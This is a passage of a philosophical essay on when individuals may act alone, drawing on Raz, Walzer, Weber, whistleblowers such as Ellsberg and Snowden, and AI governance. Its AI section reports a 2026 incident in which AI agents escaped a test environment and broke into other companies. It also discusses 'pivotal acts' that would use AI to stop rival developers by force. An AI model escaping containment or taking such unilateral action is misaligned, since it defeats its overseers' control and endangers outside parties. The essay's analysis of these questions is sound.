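The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers self-appointed actors the best reply to Estlund. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authority is a service to the people under it. Someone has authority over me if I would act better on the reasons I already have by following her instructions than by working out what to do for myself. The exception is matters where it is more important that I decide for myself, such as whom to marry. Her instructions must be based on my reasons, and once given, they replace my own assessment rather than adding to what I have to weigh.

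This account doesn't require an election or an appointment. Suppose two cars have collided on a bend at night, and a passer-by starts to direct traffic with a torch. The other drivers want to get past without hitting anyone, and she can see both sides of the bend. When she signals them to stop, they should stop even if the road looks clear, because her help is useless if each driver insists on checking. Raz thought the ability to coordinate people in this way was a major source of political authority. The passer-by has acquired some of that authority by being useful, but only over this bend and only until the police arrive.

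Raz's critics think his test is too easy to pass. Stephen Darwall points out that a client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but she doesn't owe the adviser obedience. Raz could answer that people are free not to pursue money. In a harder case from Thomas Christiano, the Nazis ask a man called George to run a chemical weapons factory. George opposes them, but he accepts because he knows he would be worse at the job than anyone else they might choose. He serves his own purposes best by following their orders, so by Raz's test the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams suggests adding that an authority must be trustworthy and must accept responsibility for its power over others. Competence alone would then not be enough to give the hero authority.

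Secret action causes a more basic problem. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes Raz as writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable." He thought that people who follow an authority still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow, as they do when they take advice. The drivers can see the woman with the torch and the wreck behind her, but the villagers can't judge the biologist because they don't know she exists. She hasn't given them any instruction to follow, and is acting on her own opinion of what their reasons are.

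Force bypasses people's judgement in a similar way. If the passer-by stopped the cars by throwing nails on the road, she might prevent the same crashes, but the drivers wouldn't be accepting her authority. She might still be justified if there were no other way to save lives, but by the danger rather than by any authority over the drivers.

A hero could reject the requirement that people know who has authority over them. Kirby argues that Raz must choose between this requirement and his defence of governments that promote a true view of the good life, because that defence works only if an authority can bind people who don't recognise it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can usually know whether an authority passes Raz's test, partly because they may have no way to compare the value of a better result with that of deciding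 for themselves. A villager, for example, would have to weigh fewer dead children against having a say in what lives in his fields. The biologist is right to take seriously that many parents would give up their say without hesitation, but that is a reason to ask them first.

### Taking charge of the future

In *Against responsibility* (2017), Hoffman objects to self-appointed heroes because of what they do to other people, whether or not they have a right to act. He was writing about people around him, many of them effective altruists, who felt responsible for the future of the universe. He argues that people try to control whatever they take responsibility for, so those who take responsibility for everything will try to control everything.

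According to one argument, someone who feels responsible for the whole world can't regard her money as her own, because the price of a cup of coffee could feed a poor family for a day. The same reasoning extends to other people's money. In Hoffman's example, Alice gives to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to one that prevents malaria. Anyone who wants the most good done would prefer that Bob had Alice's money. A person who has given up the right to keep her own money for her own purposes has no principled reason to respect Alice's right to hers, so she will end up overriding other people's rights as she did her own.

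Her plan, then, is to gain control and use it for everyone's good. People with all sorts of goals also want control, so she will have many rivals, and her methods will look much like theirs. Hoffman expects that she will never get as far as using it for good, in which case her effect on the world will be whatever she did while trying to get it. Meanwhile she has reasons to hide information others might misuse, tell people simplified stories that make them act as she wants, and collect resources before she has any use for them. Others will notice and defend themselves, and she will have to fight harder. Well-meaning people can't avoid this by recognising one another and joining forces, since anyone can claim to want power for the greater good.

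He also points out that if each person is responsible for everything, people count the same good many times over. Suppose two donors each value a project at $5,000, and it needs $4,000 from each of them. Each compares the full $5,000 benefit with her own $4,000 and thinks the project is worth funding, although together they would spend $8,000 to get that benefit.

The weak point in Hoffman's argument is its first step, because people can take responsibility for a result without trying to control everyone who contributes to it. The sidekicks Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg defended, for example, feel responsible for a project that somebody else leads. One of Hoffman's readers replied that rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best results overall, already deals with his worries. It does deal with many of them, since someone who cares about results can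 count her neighbours' mistrust as a bad result. Hoffman's argument is most convincing about people who see everyone else as an obstacle or a tool, but he doesn't try to show how common such people are. In his own work, he introduces donors to people they may want to support and helps them think, but he usually goes no further, because doing more would replace their knowledge with his.

### Supreme emergency

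If a child is bleeding to death and my neighbour won't lend me his car, most people think I would be allowed to take it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a far larger exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that soldiers must not deliberately attack civilians, but that a nation fighting a just war may be permitted to do so if it is truly necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. He called this a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Churchill. The danger must also be of an unusual and horrible kind.

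Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when it had hardly any other way to strike Nazi Germany. According to The Past's *War Classics*, Walzer thought the bombing was no longer justified once Germany was clearly going to lose. The heaviest raids came after that point, in 1944 and 1945. So even if he was right about the exception, Britain kept bombing long after it had stopped applying.

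Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends a very narrow supreme emergency exception against critics who say it contradicts Walzer's rejection of utilitarianism and his condemnation of terrorism by non-state groups. The criticism about terrorism matters most for self-appointed actors. If a government may kill civilians to save its people from a horror, it is hard to see why a persecuted group without a government may not do the same. Schwenkenbecher accepts that such a group may do so to prevent genocide or ethnic cleansing, but only as a last resort, in proportion to the danger, and with a public declaration. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could claim the exception too. If a sincere belief that disaster is near is enough, they could, since desperate people on every side of a war believe this.

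Walzer was also writing about governments, whose job is to defend their people. In February 1944 Bishop George Bell condemned the bombing in the House of Lords. He failed to stop it, but he knew whom to blame and where to object. Someone who acts alone does not have the job of defending a people, and she decides for herself whether an emergency exists.

This matters little for the bleeding child, because I am the only person there and have only minutes. When a danger affects more people, more of them have a claim to be heard, and there is often more time to hear them. Malaria kills children every year, but the biologist can talk to the health ministry tomorrow. Walzer thought that even in a real supreme emergency, leaders who order the killing of civilians have dirty hands, so they can't expect their victims to agree that they did nothing wrong.

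### Pivotal acts

Some people who think advanced AI could kill everyone believe they face a greater emergency than any in Walzer's book. In their debates, a "pivotal act" is a single large action by one group that would decisively change humanity's prospects. The usual argument for planning one is that very capable AI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first group to build it makes it safe, some other group will probably build an unsafe version later. On this view, the first group should use its AI to stop everyone else, by force if necessary.

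The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepted the first two steps in 2022 but denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that a company with powerful AI could show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments regulate everyone, so it wouldn't have to stop the others by itself. He also argued that intending a pivotal act does harm even if the company never performs it. Departing employees would spread the news, and rivals, fearing an attack, would take more risks in a hurry to get there first. The company would have to hire people who were willing to act against the rest of the world, and those people would find it hard to trust one another. If they got a powerful system, they would be under pressure to use it before someone stopped them.

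Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that many institutions could together bring about the same outcome as one group acting alone. For example, states and companies could each build and install separate parts of a worldwide system for shutting down AI that is out of control. This would take a great deal of agreement, and he doesn't promise that it would work. But the world would change a piece at a time, and nobody would have to fear that one group was about to transform it alone.

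Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had deliberately used an alarming example of a pivotal act so that nobody could miss how frightening such acts are. His criticism is fair, because a measure doesn't become mild when many governments adopt it, but it doesn't show that the two plans are equally objectionable. A jailer and a vigilante might lock up the same man for the same crime, but on Estlund's view only the jailer has the right to. A system that many governments have agreed to is also open to objection and amendment in ways that a company's secret plan is not.

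Other critics doubted that heroic acts are a good way to make any complex system safe. A nuclear power station is safe because it has many layers of protection, even if brave firefighters occasionally save one. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a general rule against heroism doesn't help people recognize an exception, and that if AI is unlike anything before it, people who trust the rule will die because they followed it.

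That is true, but by Yudkowsky's own argument about corrupted hardware, feeling sure that AI is the exception is only weak evidence that it is. Settling the question takes specific evidence about AI, not a rule of thumb or a strong conviction. People who have such evidence can show it to others, as Critch wants them to do.

They also disagree about whether showing people evidence will work. One reader of Critch's argument objected that it's no use calling something the United Nations' job if you can't persuade the United Nations to care. Anyone sure that institutions won't listen until it is too late will find Critch's plan hopeless, however legitimate it would be. Critch could reply that a plan that makes rivals race faster may be worse than one that achieves nothing. In 2022 there was little evidence about how institutions would respond to alarming AI systems, but now there is some.

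### Companies founded to make AI safe

Some founders of the leading AI companies appointed themselves to a task that affects everyone, though the companies say they don't plan to take over the world. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and some of them feared what would happen if Google controlled the technology. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building such AI first. A group of its employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that powerful AI was probably coming regardless, so careful developers should be among the leaders, where they could study the most capable systems and influence the rules.

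The argument that someone worse will do it otherwise may well be sincere, and it may be correct. But any company with a less careful rival can make it truthfully. That includes every company except the least careful one, which probably believes the argument too. Each new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry, which is why Wei Dai blames heroic responsibility for part of the race.

These founders say their product might endanger people who never buy or use it. By their own account, then, building it is a large-scale action, and their customers' consent doesn't cover everyone else.

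OpenAI's founders saw part of this problem and gave control of the company to a non-profit board whose duty was to humanity, not investors. When the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them offering to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

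The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, so the dismissal wasn't a coup. But nobody outside OpenAI had chosen the directors, and humanity hadn't appointed them to protect it, just as it hadn't appointed Altman to build AI. On Raz's view, people need to be able to see why following an authority would serve their own purposes, but the directors explained so little that employees had almost no way to judge whether they were right. The board's power over the company turned out to depend on those employees' cooperation. Perhaps even a full explanation wouldn't have won it, since many of them were about to sell valuable shares and stood to lose from the dismissal.

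By 2026, many people inside these companies were saying openly that no company could deal with the danger alone. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident shook even Altman, who said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* put the number of signatures at 1,224 and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

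The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary, but didn't ask for one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing down together, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, one player's sacrifice may not solve the problem, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind while the danger continues. This gives the signatories a good reason to want an agreement, but it also gives each company an excuse to keep racing until there is one.

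The letter is some evidence for Critch's view that alarming events can change minds, although nobody staged the break-ins as a demonstration. It is weaker evidence that institutions will act in time, because a request for tools is much less than an international agreement. In September, state lawmakers who had led the passage of what they called the country's three strongest AI safety laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all the leading companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, and said that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

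Amodei made a similar case that month in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them and coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

An agreement among the companies would reduce the pressure to race, but it wouldn't make their decisions legitimate, because it would exclude everyone else. A vote among gene-drive laboratories would exclude the villagers in the same way. The American government could speak for American voters but not for the rest of the world, which is a reason for the signatories to want an international effort.

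A company needs much less authority to restrain itself than to go ahead. When Anthropic lets evaluators in, or OpenAI pauses its own training, as Altman said it did after the break-ins, customers and investors may lose something, but neither company exposes strangers to a danger they never accepted. Neither good intentions nor a worse competitor gives a company the right to decide, for the rest of the world, to build a system that it thinks could kill everyone.

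## Conditions under which acting alone might be justified

Someone could accept every objection to self-appointed heroes and still think that a clerk is right to leak proof of torture in his ministry. The natural middle position is that people have no general duty to act alone, but may do so if they meet certain conditions. Philosophers have proposed such conditions for employees who expose their employers, citizens who break the law in protest, and people who go to war, but some need adapting to apply to self-appointed heroes in general.

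### Whistleblowers, protesters and soldiers

The American business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing. Lee (2006) quotes a version for engineers in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. An engineer may go public about a dangerous product if the harm would be serious, she has told her superiors, and she has then tried every other channel in the company, including the board. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that whistleblowers often suffer for what they do, and that nobody has to make a huge sacrifice for an attempt that will probably fail.

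De George therefore allows an engineer to accuse her company without evidence that would convince an outsider. That standard is tolerable for an accusation, because the company can answer it and regulators can investigate, but it is too lenient for someone who will act directly on her belief. The biologist should need evidence that would convince an impartial observer for releasing her mosquitoes to be even permissible, not just obligatory.

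Rawls wrote his conditions for protesters in a nearly just democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he thought they should oppose serious and long-standing injustice, appeal to principles that most citizens share, and break the law only as a last resort. They should also coordinate with other minorities who have equally good grounds for disobedience. Rawls worried that the groups together might do too much damage to the legal order, even if each was right to protest. This last condition resembles a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, though it addresses a different problem. Critics reply that a group shouldn't lose its justification because other groups refuse to cooperate.

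Rawls was less strict than De George about last resorts. He pointed out that people can always make one more legal appeal, so he required only that earlier attempts, including other people's, had shown the majority to be immovable or indifferent. This seems more sensible, since under a stricter rule a health ministry could keep the biologist waiting forever by answering her letters without acting on them.

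Just war theorists also require that force be a last resort, that it have a reasonable prospect of success, and that it be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm is not excessive compared with the good. Requiring a prospect of success is controversial for protest, because protest can seem most justified when a situation looks hopeless. Even a failed protest may help for a while, as when people delay loggers by hugging trees. A hunger striker may pursue a hopeless cause because the health she risks is her own, but a hero who endangers other people needs a fair chance of achieving something for them.

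Just-war theorists traditionally hold that only a legitimate authority may start a war. A self-appointed actor fails this test by definition, so anyone who applies the other just-war tests to her needs a substitute for this one. The most likely substitute is the agreement of the people she will affect.

### Covert and uncivil resistance

Rawls expected protesters to act openly and accept arrest. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that this excludes too much. She calls disobedience "uncivil" if it is covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive, and she thinks some uncivil disobedience is justified even in a legitimate democracy.

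Delmas also goes beyond the middle position, because she holds that people sometimes have a duty to resist. Philosophers usually base the duty to obey the law on justice, fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger, or membership of a political community. Delmas argues that each of these can also require disobedience. For instance, if I should obey the law because a working legal system protects other people from danger, I have the same kind of reason to break a law that forbids me to shelter refugees. Her duty is much milder than the one Harry describes to Hermione. People may choose when and how to fulfil it, other considerations can outweigh it, and it doesn't demand heroic sacrifice, although it rules out doing nothing.

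Many philosophers object that uncivil tactics drive away potential allies. HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) replies that the evidence these philosophers cite concerns violence, and that covert or offensive acts need not be violent. In 1971, for example, activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed the files to newspapers and members of Congress. The files helped expose the bureau's campaign against dissidents, and the burglars hid their identities for four decades.

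They kept their names secret but gave the evidence to people who could judge it, whereas the biologist would hide the act itself. Hackers who disable an institution's computers fall in between, because the victims notice the disruption at once but may not know whom to respond to. *Disruptive Disobedience* (Edyvane and Kulenovic, 2017) points out that such acts fit badly with standards that require acting publicly and accepting the legal consequences.

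In an interview for NU Political Review's *All About Incivility* (2019), Delmas said that each type of protest needs its own method of assessment. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) proposes three conditions for justified leaks of classified information in a democracy. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful means first, unless they would be useless, and should take serious precautions to limit the harm.

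### A combined list

A list for all self-appointed actors can only be rough. But these accounts overlap a good deal, and together they suggest that someone who faces a serious wrong or danger may act alone if:

1. she has evidence that other people can check;
2. she has tried the ordinary channels, or other people's attempts have shown that they don't work;
3. she limits the harm, and what remains is small compared with the good she can realistically expect to do;
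4. she chooses steps that can be reversed, where there are any;
5. she has consulted the people affected, or has good reason to think they would agree;
6. she reveals afterwards what she did, so that others can judge it and correct it.

The writing on whistleblowers and protesters pays less attention to reversibility and consultation, which matter most when someone makes the change herself.

Delmas doesn't regard her own conditions as strictly necessary or sufficient, and these six aren't either. A rescuer, for example, doesn't need to consult a man who is unconscious. But someone who can't meet one condition should have to meet the others more fully. The biologist can't reverse a gene drive and hasn't asked the villagers, so she would need overwhelming evidence and a ministry that had plainly failed. Even then, she should probably stop if the villagers refused.

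### Daniel Ellsberg

Daniel Ellsberg comes closer to meeting the conditions than most people who have acted alone. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon. He had helped plan the escalation of the Vietnam War in the mid-1960s, and he later worked on a secret 47-volume history of American policy in Vietnam, now called the Pentagon Papers. It showed that successive governments had misled the public about the war. In October 1969 he began to photocopy the history at night with Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague.

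Ellsberg's evidence was the government's own documents, so readers didn't have to take his word for it. He also tried other channels before going to the press. From late 1969 he gave parts of the study to Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The defence secretary refused Fulbright's request to release it. In early 1971 Ellsberg approached Senator George McGovern, who seemed willing to make the papers public but then decided against it. About 17 months after he started copying the papers, Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at *The New York Times*, which began publishing them in June 1971.

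Ellsberg kept four volumes on diplomatic negotiations from the newspapers because he didn't want to disrupt efforts to end the war. The government claimed that publication endangered troops and national security, but Delmas says no evidence ever confirmed this. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

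Nobody could take Ellsberg's disclosure back, but it left decisions about the war to Congress and the voters. Asking the public whether it wanted to know the secret would have revealed it. He had good reason to think many citizens would want to know how their government had led them into a war, even if others would have preferred him to keep quiet.

When a court temporarily stopped *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg went into hiding and gave copies to other newspapers. On 28 June 1971 he surrendered in Boston and admitted what he had done. Prosecutors charged him with espionage, theft and conspiracy, which together carried up to 115 years in prison. In May 1973 the judge, William Matthew Byrne, dismissed all the charges because of government misconduct. Men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the government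 had recorded some of Ellsberg's telephone calls and then failed to produce the records. No jury ever decided whether he was guilty, and the judge did not rule that he had been right, although people sometimes treat the dismissal as a vindication.

Ellsberg's prospect of success is the most doubtful part of the case. He wanted to end the war, but American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. By De George's standard he probably had no duty to leak, because he had no strong evidence that publicity would stop the killing. If his aim was to let citizens judge the war for themselves, he achieved it almost at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the philosopher Michael Davis's view that an employee must speak up when her own work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong, whether or not speaking up prevents it. That view also fits Ellsberg well.

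### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden's case is harder to judge. In 2013, as a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about surveillance. The first article revealed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything.

Like Ellsberg, Snowden had official documents that others could check, but he made much less use of the ordinary channels. He said he had raised concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. Delmas accepts that Snowden did not try to go up the chain of command, but thinks he had good reason to expect that it would fail. Four NSA whistleblowers had tried lawful means before him. One of them, Thomas Drake, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general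 and the intelligence committees in Congress. He later gave unclassified information to a newspaper, and prosecutors then charged him under the Espionage Act, though they dropped those charges just before his trial.

Senator Ron Wyden's experience also supports Snowden's case for acting alone. Wyden sat on the Senate intelligence committee and knew about the telephone programme. From 2011 he warned that Americans would be angry to learn how their government was secretly interpreting the law, but the secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. If a senator who opposed the programme couldn't start a public debate about it, a contractor's complaint was unlikely to.

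In December 2013 two federal judges disagreed about whether the programme was lawful. In 2014 an independent federal board reported that it knew of no threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on such a scale, and Congress ended the programme that year with the USA Freedom Act. Another appeals court ruled in 2020 that the programme had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional. Snowden couldn't have known in 2013 how the courts would rule. Delmas argues that he didn't need to, because the public ought to have known about the programme even if it was legal.

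The evidence about harm is much less clear. Delmas thinks the way Snowden released the documents was "quite exemplary", because instead of publishing them himself he gave them to experienced journalists, who edited them carefully. But many of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' telephone records. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence programmes unrelated to individual privacy, and that he had done tremendous damage. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, accused the committee of getting basic facts wrong. Much of the evidence about damage is classified, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

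Snowden also told a Hong Kong newspaper that the United States had hacked computers in China. This disclosure is hard to defend as a way of telling Americans what their government was doing to them, although people in China also have an interest in privacy. He revealed his identity within days, but he did so from Hong Kong and then went to Russia, out of reach of the American courts.

The fairest verdict on Snowden is probably mixed. His case for revealing the telephone programme is nearly as strong as Ellsberg's. The case for taking and handing over so much else is weaker, and a person who acts alone should have to justify each part of what she does. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate, but had broken the law and harmed American interests.

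### Who applies the conditions

The obvious objection is that the would-be hero applies the conditions herself, even though her judgement is in doubt. If she badly wants to act, she may easily decide that the ordinary channels are useless, the harm will be small and the villagers would agree.

Delmas considers this objection to leaking, in which a government employee decides alone what the public should know. She replies that past leakers exposed secrets that almost everyone agreed the public should know. She adds that the risk from deluded leakers is "next to null" if they properly follow her conditions on lawful channels and harm. The first reply depends partly on which leaks people remember. She assumes too much in the second, because the leaker also decides what counts as following the conditions properly.

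A leaker can be sincere, try other channels first and still misjudge the harm, as one of Delmas's own examples shows. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, leaked about 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, including diplomatic cables that named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Manning had reported an earlier concern to a superior, who told her to drop it, and had tried to contact *The New York Times*. Delmas thinks the leaks greatly benefited the public, but that it is reasonable to say Manning and WikiLeaks were not careful enough with the cables.

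The objection is weaker when other people can check whether someone met a condition. Fulbright could confirm that Ellsberg had come to him, but nobody can confirm that a senator would have been useless to Snowden, though that is plausible. A would-be hero should therefore rely on the exceptions as little as she can. Writing down beforehand what she expects to happen and what would make her stop would also help keep her from quietly changing the standard later. The conditions are useful to her colleagues too, since one she asks for help can refuse if she has no evidence to show him or won't say whom she has consulted.

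### Outside checks

Someone considering acting alone can show her plan to a critic who expects it to be a bad idea and would enjoy proving it. The critic is less likely than a friend to share her assumptions, and will look for harm she has overlooked. This takes little effort and can reveal problems before any damage occurs. But she is free to ignore the criticism, and if she is strongly committed to her mission, she may take the critic's hostility as proof that the critic doesn't understand.

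Giving someone else a veto is a stronger check. Leakers who let newspaper editors decide what to publish give up some control, though how much depends on how they choose the editors. Snowden said he had avoided *The New York Times* partly because it had once held back a story about NSA wiretapping for more than a year at the government's request. He had reason to think the newspaper too deferential, but a veto is a weaker check when the leaker picks someone who is unlikely to use it. It is weaker still if the leaker can take the same documents to another newspaper after a refusal, because the most willing editor then decides, as in the unilateralist's curse. For the veto to restrain leakers, they have to agree in advance to accept a refusal, even if they still think it is wrong.

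Someone acting alone can learn what her plan does by first trying it on a small scale, which no reader or editor can show her. Suppose 190 people are about to carry out harmful plans of equal size. Each first tries her plan on 1% of the people it would affect, and the trial reveals the harm four times out of five. Then 152 of them stop after doing 1% of the damage, and 38 go ahead. The total harm falls by almost four-fifths, even though no one's judgement has improved. The method fails if the harm appears only at full scale or many years later, or if the trial itself can't be contained.

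A trial of a gene drive would be hard to contain, so Target Malaria, a research project that hopes eventually to use gene drives in Africa, started with something safer. In 2019, after years of discussions with villagers and approval from the national biosafety agency, its researchers released genetically modified mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes were sterile males and carried no gene drive, so the modification could not persist. In August 2025, after a further release of modified mosquitoes, the country's military government ordered the project to stop. Anyone who gives others a veto has to accept that they may use it badly, and if the researchers are right about what gene drives could do, a long delay may lead to many more deaths from malaria.

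## Who pays when the hero is wrong

A person can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. Suppose the biologist met them as well as anyone releasing a gene drive could, and malaria almost vanished for fifteen years. Suppose the mosquitoes then evolved resistance to the gene drive and malaria returned. It would kill adults as well as children, because the adults would have lost the partial immunity that repeated infection gives.

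Self-appointed actors often say they are prepared to bear the consequences. The biologist might mean that she would feel guilty, accept punishment, or make up for the loss. The last would help the families most, but she almost certainly couldn't do it.

### Making good the loss

A driver who scrapes a parked car can leave a note and pay for the repair. This works because the damage is small, money can undo it, and she knows whose car it is. None of that would be true if the return of malaria killed 10,000 people. If the biologist handed over everything she earned in her life, say $3 million, each family would get $300. She also wouldn't know whom to pay, because no one could tell which people had died because of her mosquitoes and which would have died anyway.

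A hero who can't pay for all the damage she might cause also has less financial reason to be careful. Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they own too little to pay what a court might order, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such people have too little incentive to avoid accidents. Someone with $500,000 and a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage would pay at most $50,000 on average, while the expected damage is $100 million. A hero may care about the other $99.95 million for moral reasons, but other people bear that risk.

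Countries partly solve this problem for drivers by making them buy insurance. The insurer can pay for far more damage than the driver could, and it charges her according to its own estimate of the risk. A hero who works openly, unlike one who works in secret, could ask insurers to cover her plan. If they all refused, that would be some evidence that the plan was too risky, although insurers also avoid sound projects whose risks they can't estimate.

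### Feeling guilty

In January 1919, with Germany in revolution, the sociologist Max Weber gave a lecture to students in Munich called "Politics as a Vocation". He contrasted two attitudes to political action, an ethics of conviction and an ethics of responsibility. Someone who follows the first does what she believes is right and leaves the results to God or history. If the results are bad, she blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows the second allows for people's ordinary faults and answers for the foreseeable results of what she does. Weber's example of conviction was a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his campaign will provoke a crackdown and leave the workers worse off.

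Heroic responsibility sounds like Weber's ethics of responsibility, since Harry won't let Hermione blame anyone else for a bad result. But Harry also wants her to do whatever it takes, and Weber had noticed how easily people of conviction come to accept any means. He saw some who had preached love against violence call for one last violent act to end all violence. Under an ethics of responsibility, they would have to ask what usually follows such acts.

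Weber thought politicians needed more than calculation. He admired a mature person who feels the weight of the consequences and still, at some point, says as Luther did that he can do no other. Such a person knows that politics works through force and that he may lose his soul by using it, and the harm he suffers is mostly inward.

In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), Michael Walzer imagined a decent politician whose police have captured a rebel leader. The prisoner knows, or probably knows, where his group has hidden bombs that will explode in apartment buildings within a day. The politician thinks torture is abominable, but he orders it. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still have done wrong, which Walzer called having dirty hands. He argued that a good man in that position would feel guilty, and that people should want him to,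 because a politician who felt nothing would find it easier to order torture again.

Walzer's objection to Weber was that nobody else can see the politician's suffering or set a limit to it. The politician decides for himself how guilty to feel, and observers may suspect him of hypocrisy. Moreover, the prisoner in the example only probably knows about the bombs. If he knows nothing, the politician has tortured him for no benefit, and may feel exactly as guilty as if the torture had saved hundreds of people.

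Guilt may lead a person to apologise, tell the truth about what happened and stop, but it can also turn her attention from her victims to herself. Hannah Arendt described an extreme form of this in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, taught his men to think about the terrible things they had to watch in the course of duty rather than the terrible things they did to people. Their distress became a reason to admire their devotion, and made it easier for them to go on killing.

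### Accepting punishment

Walzer preferred the answer he found in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949), about the Russian revolutionaries who killed Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle, in 1905. Ivan Kaliayev can't throw his bomb when he sees two children in the duke's carriage, but he kills the duke two days later. He believes that killing is wrong and that he must die for it, so he refuses a pardon and goes willingly to the gallows. Walzer favored this view because it makes people think about what punishment would fit the crime. He added that politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state seldom face such a punishment.

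The play also has a scene that tests what a hero's death does for the people he has harmed. The duke's widow visits Kaliayev in prison and wants him to live and accept that he is a murderer. He answers that he would be a murderer only if he didn't die. So he dies to preserve his own view of what he has done, against the wishes of the person he has hurt most. In the real assassination, the bomb also fatally wounded the duke's coachman, whose family gained nothing from Kaliayev's hanging either.

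Victims may still want the offender punished, because punishment can show them that other people recognise the wrong and may stop her from repeating it. But her consent adds little to these benefits, and one life is the most she can offer, whether she has killed one person or 10,000. A hero who thinks of prison as compensation for her crime may come to believe that serving the sentence gives her the right to commit it, but legislators don't set prison sentences at a level that would compensate anyone.

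Martin Luther King gave a different reason for accepting the penalty. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" he said that someone who breaks an unjust law openly and lovingly, and is willing to go to jail to rouse the conscience of the community, shows the highest respect for law. Rawls argued similarly that accepting punishment shows the majority that a protester is sincere and faithful to the law in general. Someone who was only pretending would probably be less willing to accept it.

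Both men were explaining how a protester persuades people who still have to decide. The argument also fits Daniel Ellsberg's surrender in 1971, when Congress and the voters could still respond to what he had revealed. It fits the biologist badly, because the villagers would still have the mosquitoes after she gave herself up. Surrendering the morning after the release would still be very useful, since scientists could question her and perhaps limit the damage. Her willingness to go to prison would also show that she had meant well, but not that the gene drive was safe.

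### Doctors who experiment on themselves

Some people bear most of the harm from their own mistakes. In the early 1980s the Australian doctor Barry Marshall believed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* caused stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists blamed ulcers on stress and acid, and Marshall had failed to infect piglets. In 1984, after a colleague examined his stomach and found it healthy, he drank a culture of the bacteria. Within about a week he was vomiting, and a second examination showed that his stomach was inflamed and the bacteria were growing in it. Further studies of patients were needed to show that the bacteria caused ulcers. Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

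Marshall acted on his own authority, without asking his hospital's ethics committee. His experiment is much easier to defend than the biologist's release, because the person who made the decision was also the one who became ill. He understood the risk better than almost anyone, he could take antibiotics, and every later patient could refuse the treatment that followed from his work. He carried nearly all the risk himself, but his wife, who learned the details only afterwards, worried that he would infect the family.

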